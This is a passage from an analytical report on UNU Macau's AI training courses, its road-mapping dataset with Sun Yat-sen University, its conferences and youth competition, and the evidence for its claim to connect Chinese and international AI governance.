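The evidence that activities took place is clearest for the courses, because UNU Macau has published their dates and student numbers. In August 2026 it taught 25 students from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan for four days. The programme covered the politics of AI and "The Myth of Neutrality", the use of AI in disaster management, and AI tools for academic work, according to UNU Macau (2026). UNU fellows talked about their research and careers, and the students drafted and presented proposals for AI projects.

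Four participants gave their impressions in UNU Macau's *What Students Say About Our Summer Training Programme 2026* (2026). They studied education, computer science, medicine and foreign languages, so the course brought different subjects together. The computer science student came to see that powerful technology is not necessarily meaningful, and the education student realised that the field could be useful to international organisations. The medical student praised the "cross-cultural collaboration", although everyone on the course came from the same university.

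These comments are plausible, but the institute chose them for publicity. A survey of all 25 students would be more convincing, as would evidence that one of the groups continued its project after going home.

The April 2026 course for Northwestern Polytechnical's teachers suited capacity-building better, because each teacher can pass on what they learned to many students. The teachers studied AI ethics, AI tools for research, the use of language models to simulate policies, and new ways of teaching. Many said afterwards that the course would change how they taught, according to UNU Macau. Asking them for a revised syllabus or assignment a year later would be a fairly easy way to check whether it did.

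Because UNU Macau has not published its fees or named a funder, a university comparing offers should ask for the full cost. One course had 25 students for four days and the other had 13 teachers for three, so the cost per person could be high once travel and hotels in Macau are included. Each course was for a single university, which suggests the institute tailors them to the client. The University of Macau's course, by contrast, has mixed students from several mainland institutions.

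### Joint research with Sun Yat-sen University

The clearest research result with a mainland university came from outside the hubs. In March 2026, researchers from UNU Macau, Sun Yat-sen University in Guangdong and other institutions released SYSU-HiRoads, a set of labelled satellite images for training and testing road-mapping software. *Mapping Roads More Openly* (Liu and Chen, 2026) explains that many existing datasets show either where roads are or how they connect, but fewer also distinguish major roads from secondary and local ones.

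SYSU-HiRoads combines all three kinds of information, labelling each road's surface, centre line and importance on a three-level scale. Its 1,079 image tiles are from Henan Province in central China, and each pixel represents 0.8 metres on the ground.

Liu and Chen report an area of about 3,631 square kilometres, but at the stated resolution the tiles would cover only about 724 square kilometres. The larger figure may refer to the region from which the team selected the tiles, which is worth checking before using the data.

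The team also built RoadReasoner, a program that finds roads, reconstructs the network and then classifies each road using a model that handles both images and text. It classified roads with 72.6 per cent overall accuracy. Its F1 score, which penalises both false detections and missed cases, was 64.2 per cent. These results leave plenty of room for improvement, which is useful in a dataset meant for testing other researchers' methods.

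The accompanying paper, *A Large-Scale Remote Sensing Dataset* by Han, Xie and Chen (2026), lists UNU Macau and Sun Yat-sen University's school of geospatial engineering in Zhuhai, just across the border from Macau, as author affiliations. Such co-authored work is hard to find between the institute and Macau's own universities. But the dataset carries Sun Yat-sen's initials, and the university may well have done most of the work.

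The listed institutions also include the transport bureau of Nanhai, a district of Foshan in Guangdong. The bureau could use the software to help maintain its roads, but the images show Henan, hundreds of kilometres away, and Liu and Chen describe planning and maintenance only as possible uses.

Liu and Chen don't mention an MOU behind the project, which seems to have depended on researchers interested in the same problem. The team released the data under an open licence on Zenodo, a public research archive, so outsiders can examine it. Zenodo's download counts, and later papers that test new methods on the dataset, would show whether anyone else is using it.

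## Shared events and the claim to connect Chinese and international AI governance

UNU Macau claims a role well beyond courses, internships and datasets. In the brochure for its 2026 conference, it calls itself "a bridge to facilitate dialogue between the Global North and the Global South", and between the "cultural East and West". After its 2025 events, it promised to continue as a bridge for international cooperation, technological innovation and youth development.

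These phrases are vague about whom the institute connects. They don't mention China's AI regulators or any UN body that works on AI rules. They also sometimes describe the city as the bridge instead of the institute. On its 2026 conference page, for example, UNU Macau wrote of Macau's "role as a bridge for international AI cooperation". Macau may well be a convenient place for Chinese and foreign experts to meet, but the institute deserves credit only for what it contributes beyond the location.

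### What the claim could mean

The most modest version of the claim is that UNU Macau brings Chinese and foreign people together. An event programme and a list of participants and their affiliations would be enough to show this.

The claim could also mean that the institute carries research and proposals between Chinese institutions and UN bodies. Showing this would require a document, such as a paper with authors from both sides, a joint submission to a UN consultation, or a Chinese proposal that reached a UN committee through the institute.

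The most ambitious reading of the claim is that the institute's work changes what Chinese or UN officials decide. A rule, standard or UN text that cites the work would be some evidence of this, although officials sometimes cite a UN institute only to make a finished decision look better. Drafts that changed after the institute gave its advice would be stronger evidence.

### The conferences and the youth competition

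Since its first AI conference in 2024, the institute has combined the event with a youth competition and training.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 23–25 October | 25–26 November |
| Theme | AI and a fair digital future | AI and education |
| Conference sessions | 30 | 16, plus 12 workshops and training sessions |
| Session proposals received | Nearly 300 | 340 |
| Competition entries | 131 from 47 countries | 314 from 128 countries and regions |
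| Homes of the winning teams | Mongolia, Morocco, Singapore, France, Macau | Kenya, Brazil, South Africa, Macau |

The 2025 conference, held on 24 October, drew over 500 participants from more than 30 countries, including about 150 speakers, according to UNU Macau's *AI for Humanity*. Nearly 300 students from the Greater Bay Area also took part. If the 500 includes both the students and the speakers, only about 50 other people attended. UNU Macau does not say how it counted, and elsewhere it gives the same total for the whole three-day series.

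Some of UNU Macau's figures for the 2025 competition also conflict. It reported that teams from the Global South submitted 77 per cent of the 131 proposals, but also that they submitted only 36, which would be 27 per cent. There were 47 countries represented, and 36 is 77 per cent of 47, so both figures probably refer to countries rather than proposals.

UNU Macau's *Four Youth Teams Recognised at the AI for SDGs* (2026) reports 314 applications from 128 countries and regions for 2026. Before the event, the institute had counted more than 300 proposals from over 70. A dozen late entries could not have added some 50 countries. The institute may have counted places differently the second time, for example by including every team member's nationality, but this is a guess.

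Even on the lower count, the competition reaches many countries that rarely feature in the institute's other partnerships. The 2026 winners included an avatar that presents lessons in Kenyan Sign Language, a lesson-planning assistant for Brazilian state schools, and a tutor that South African pupils can use through WhatsApp. The Macau prize went to an offline chemistry laboratory for schools with poor internet connections. These are practical tools rather than proposals on AI governance, and no team from mainland China won in either year. The competition is therefore much better evidence for the institute's claim to connect North and South than for its claim to connect China with other countries.

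### Which Chinese institutions organised, spoke and paid

UNU Macau organises the conference itself. It thanked Tsinghua's I-AIIG as a partner in the 2025 series but did not say what I-AIIG contributed. The Macau Computer Society ran the competition's local track. Its president, Samuel Chan, sits on the institute's advisory board and chaired a conference session on Macau's uses of AI in autonomous driving, respiratory disease and epidemic warnings.

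The three outside keynote speakers in 2025 came from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, the American chipmaker NVIDIA and Umeå University in Sweden. Chinese scholars have also spoken at the conferences. The institute's brochure lists Xue Lan of I-AIIG as a previous speaker, probably at the 2024 conference.

In a 2025 talk on AI in higher education, Huang Ronghuai of Beijing Normal University described gaps in teaching methods, data, ethics and skills, and called for the Global South to take a larger part in policy dialogue, according to the university's *Prof. Huang Ronghuai Invited to Attend the United Nations University AI Conference*. UNU's sustainability institute in Tokyo and a UNESCO institute organised the session. Huang already held a UNESCO chair in AI and education, so he had ties to the UN system before he came to Macau.

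In 2026 the mainland partner with the clearest role was the College of Education for the Future at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus. The Asia-Europe Foundation organised a fellowship with the college, UNU Macau, the University of Cambridge's digital education initiative and other partners. About 50 education specialists were to spend five days together, including one day at the UNU Macau conference, and write white papers on the future of teacher education. The fellowship is a good example of Chinese and European institutions working on a shared product, though the foundation probably deserves more credit for it than UNU Macau.

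UNU Macau's accounts of the 2025 conference do not name any speaker from a mainland ministry or regulator. Vincent U, who heads the Macau government's science fund, gave opening remarks for the city. The conference had some 150 speakers, so a mainland official may have attended without being mentioned, but the institute would have had good reason to publicise an official's presence.

Most of the visible funding came from companies. Three casino operators, Galaxy, Sands China and Wynn, each sponsored a venue in 2025, and a fourth, MGM, supported a session and became the conference partner in 2026. The 2025 supporters also included the Chinese AI company SenseTime, an energy company from Guangdong, Chunlai Education Group, and the British Consulate General in Hong Kong. UNU Macau has not listed what each gave.

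The 2026 sponsorship packages offered passes, speaking slots and other benefits. All three included a display table, a place on the website and a mention in the press release. Buyers of the larger two were also recognised at the opening, and buyers of the most expensive could choose three extras, such as putting their name on a dinner, a lounge or a scholarship. Galaxy also presented its own programmes for young people at the 2025 session that carried its name.

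### Carrying research and proposals between China and the UN

The institute was more active at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai than at any other mainland event, taking part in three forums.

UNU and I-AIIG co-organised the first, on 27 July. Jingbo Huang shared a panel with an adviser to Malaysia's deputy prime minister, the general counsel of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, a co-founder of Stability AI, and the chair of an AI governance association. According to UNU Macau, Huang argued that even a well-made governance framework would mean little if it overlooked the vulnerable people hit hardest by job losses and environmental harm. Marwala launched the youth competition in a remote keynote.

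The next day Huang and Samuel Chan joined a forum on governing large language models, hosted by Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and the China Internet Network Information Center, a public body under China's internet regulator. This was the institute's closest contact with the regulator in its account of the conference. The institute took part as a guest, and Chan's reported message, that regulation should be thoughtful and policymaking collaborative, was too general to amount to a proposal. Months before UNU Macau's Shanghai hub opened, Georgina Curto Rex, who now coordinates it for the institute, also spoke at a finance forum organised by East China Normal University.

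The institute's account of these forums covers speakers and themes but mentions no paper, recommendation or follow-up. The connection seems to have consisted of conversation, which may still have helped because the Shanghai hub's partners were getting to know each other at the time.

The Tsinghua hub, which UNU Macau coordinates, co-organised a forum at WAIC 2026, so UNU Macau had at least an indirect part in the conference. The conference had become much more political. China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote address, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended, according to Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026). The statement called for more AI capacity-building and for the Global South to benefit equally from AI. UNU Macau has similar priorities, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because China had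 already sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024 and did not need the institute to suggest the idea.

The book series with Springer could spread research more widely than a panel can, because other people can read and cite a book. UNU Macau calls it the first series on AI in the UN system and plans to include selected papers from the 2025 conference and the proceedings of the 2026 one. At the launch, UNU Macau gave the number of proposed volumes but not their authors or editors, so the launch does not show how large a part Chinese scholars will play. The title pages will show this as the books appear. Only later UN documents can show whether anyone at the UN uses the books.

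Submissions to UN consultations would be even better evidence. UN bodies often invite written comments while drafting a text, and many of these comments are public and name their authors. UNU Macau's reports on its 2025 conference and on WAIC do not mention a joint submission with a Chinese partner, but event reports would not normally announce one. The records of each consultation are a better place to look.

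The institute has access to people who could take a proposal further. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, sent a video message to the 2025 conference. Virginia Dignum, the keynote speaker from Umeå, was a member of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Marwala is a UN Under-Secretary-General. A Chinese researcher could have met both Dignum and Marwala in Macau on the same day.

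### Changing what either side decides

UNU Macau describes its 2025 events as "concrete actions to implement" the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In its reports on the events, it does not claim that they led a government, a standards body or a UN organ to change a text. This suggests that the institute mostly spreads goals the UN has already agreed on rather than shaping them. That is a reasonable job for a UN training institute, and it may be a valuable one in China.

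It is also early to judge the institute's influence, since three of the four hubs date from 2026 and a standard or a UN resolution can take years to draft. If the institute does influence a decision soon, it seems more likely to be one made by a smaller government than by Beijing. Macau's education bureau supported the 2026 conference and could adopt guidance from it on AI in schools. Officials from nine Portuguese-speaking countries took the institute's training in 2025, and some of their governments may have fewer experts of their own to consult. On the mainland, the institute has to compete for attention with large universities and state laboratories.

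### Objections to the connecting role

Much of the evidence comes from the organisations that held or joined the events. Even the local newspaper, Macau Post Daily, took the quotations and most of the figures in its report on the 2025 conference from the institute's statement. Beijing Normal University published its own account, but it was a participant. This matters little for dates, venues and speakers, since a false claim would be easy to expose. It matters more for head counts, as the competition figures show, and most for claims about the events' effects.

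The institute's dependence on its host government may also discourage criticism of Chinese policy. UNU Macau highlighted about a dozen of the 30 sessions from 2025. Their titles cover employment, environmental costs, ethics and peacebuilding, but none mentions surveillance, censorship or military AI. Dependence on the government could explain this absence, but so could the fact that the institute chose the programme from outside proposals on sustainable development. The sessions it did not highlight may also have covered the missing subjects.

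One can reply that people with opposing views will meet only where neither side expects to be attacked. The British Consulate General and SenseTime supported the same conference in 2025, and a more confrontational programme might have lost the support of one of them. This is a fair defence of the institute as a host, but a weaker one of its research, which should be able to reach unwelcome conclusions.

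The objection that Chinese institutions have other ways to meet international counterparts is harder to answer. On 2 December 2026, a week after UNU Macau's conference, Tsinghua University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the National University of Singapore held an international forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong, according to Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). Bin Yang, who signed the Tsinghua hub agreement, spoke for Tsinghua. Neither Legal Daily nor the state news agency's report by 谢 (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, mentions UNU. Experts from international organisations took part, and someone from UNU may have been among them, but UNU was not an organiser.

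This forum is older than the Tsinghua hub. Tsinghua and HKUST held it jointly in 2023, with over 50 experts, officials and other delegates, according to HKUST (2023). The 2025 edition was in Melbourne, and I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists Marwala in the opening ceremony. The UN Development Programme's China office also provided a panel moderator. Tsinghua can therefore bring senior UN figures to its own forum abroad without UNU Macau as a co-organiser.

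Other Chinese institutions have their own routes too:

- In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong held an AI governance conference with over 400 participants and 38 speakers, according to the HKU Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026).
- Days later the World Internet Conference, whose chairman heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, held a summit in the same city. It included a ministerial meeting, according to Digital Watch's *World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit opens in Hong Kong*. The regulator's chief engineer and a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency attended its forum on AI security, China Daily (2026) reported.
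- In August Beijing Normal University and a UNESCO institute held a conference in Beijing on AI and education, UNU Macau's own theme for 2026. China's vice minister of education spoke, and a UN Under-Secretary-General sent a video address, according to Xinhua's *AI should help ensure equal learning opportunities* (2026).

Governments are also building more formal channels, as China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) shows from the day before WAIC opened.

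UNU Macau is therefore one meeting place among many, and the others appear to have better access to mainland officials. It is not redundant, because professional networks usually overlap and each meeting brings in some new people. It is probably most useful to people who would not be invited elsewhere, such as students, teachers and junior officials from poorer countries. Senior politicians need it less. For example, a Cambodian ministry organised the July 2026 event in New York with the institute, but Cambodia's prime minister went to WAIC in person four days later.

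### How much of the work concerns severe AI risks

Very little of the events programme deals with severe risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI systems or criminals using them to make biological weapons. Of the sessions that UNU Macau highlighted in 2025, only "Interoperability in AI Safety Governance" had safety in its title. Its subject, how different countries' safety rules can work together, suits a UN institute in China well. If the session led to a published comparison of Chinese and foreign rules, that would help AI governance more than most of the other sessions.

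The 2026 conference was almost entirely about education. The brochure's five proposed workshop tracks covered lesson design, job skills, schools with few resources, teacher training, and misinformation and assessment. UNU announced the results under a headline about a "human-centred approach to AI and education". UNU Macau's *AI Conference Day* also lists sessions on algorithmic accountability, human agency and international AI cooperation, which touch on wider risks. Among the mainland partnerships, the main exception to this focus on education is the Tsinghua hub, which plans joint studies of AI risk monitoring.

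Tsinghua's own forum gave the subject more attention. In Melbourne in 2025, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, gave a short address, and one panel that included a Tsinghua professor set out to produce a shared map of the most urgent safety risks and a list of proposed actions. The World Internet Conference's April forum, whose organisers included China's national cyber emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, also planned to discuss version 2.0 of an AI safety governance framework and the risks of AI agents (World Internet Conference (2026)). A foreign organisation that wants to discuss severe risks with Chinese experts would probably do better to approach Tsinghua directly, while one that works on AI in schools or digital inclusion has more reason to start with UNU Macau.
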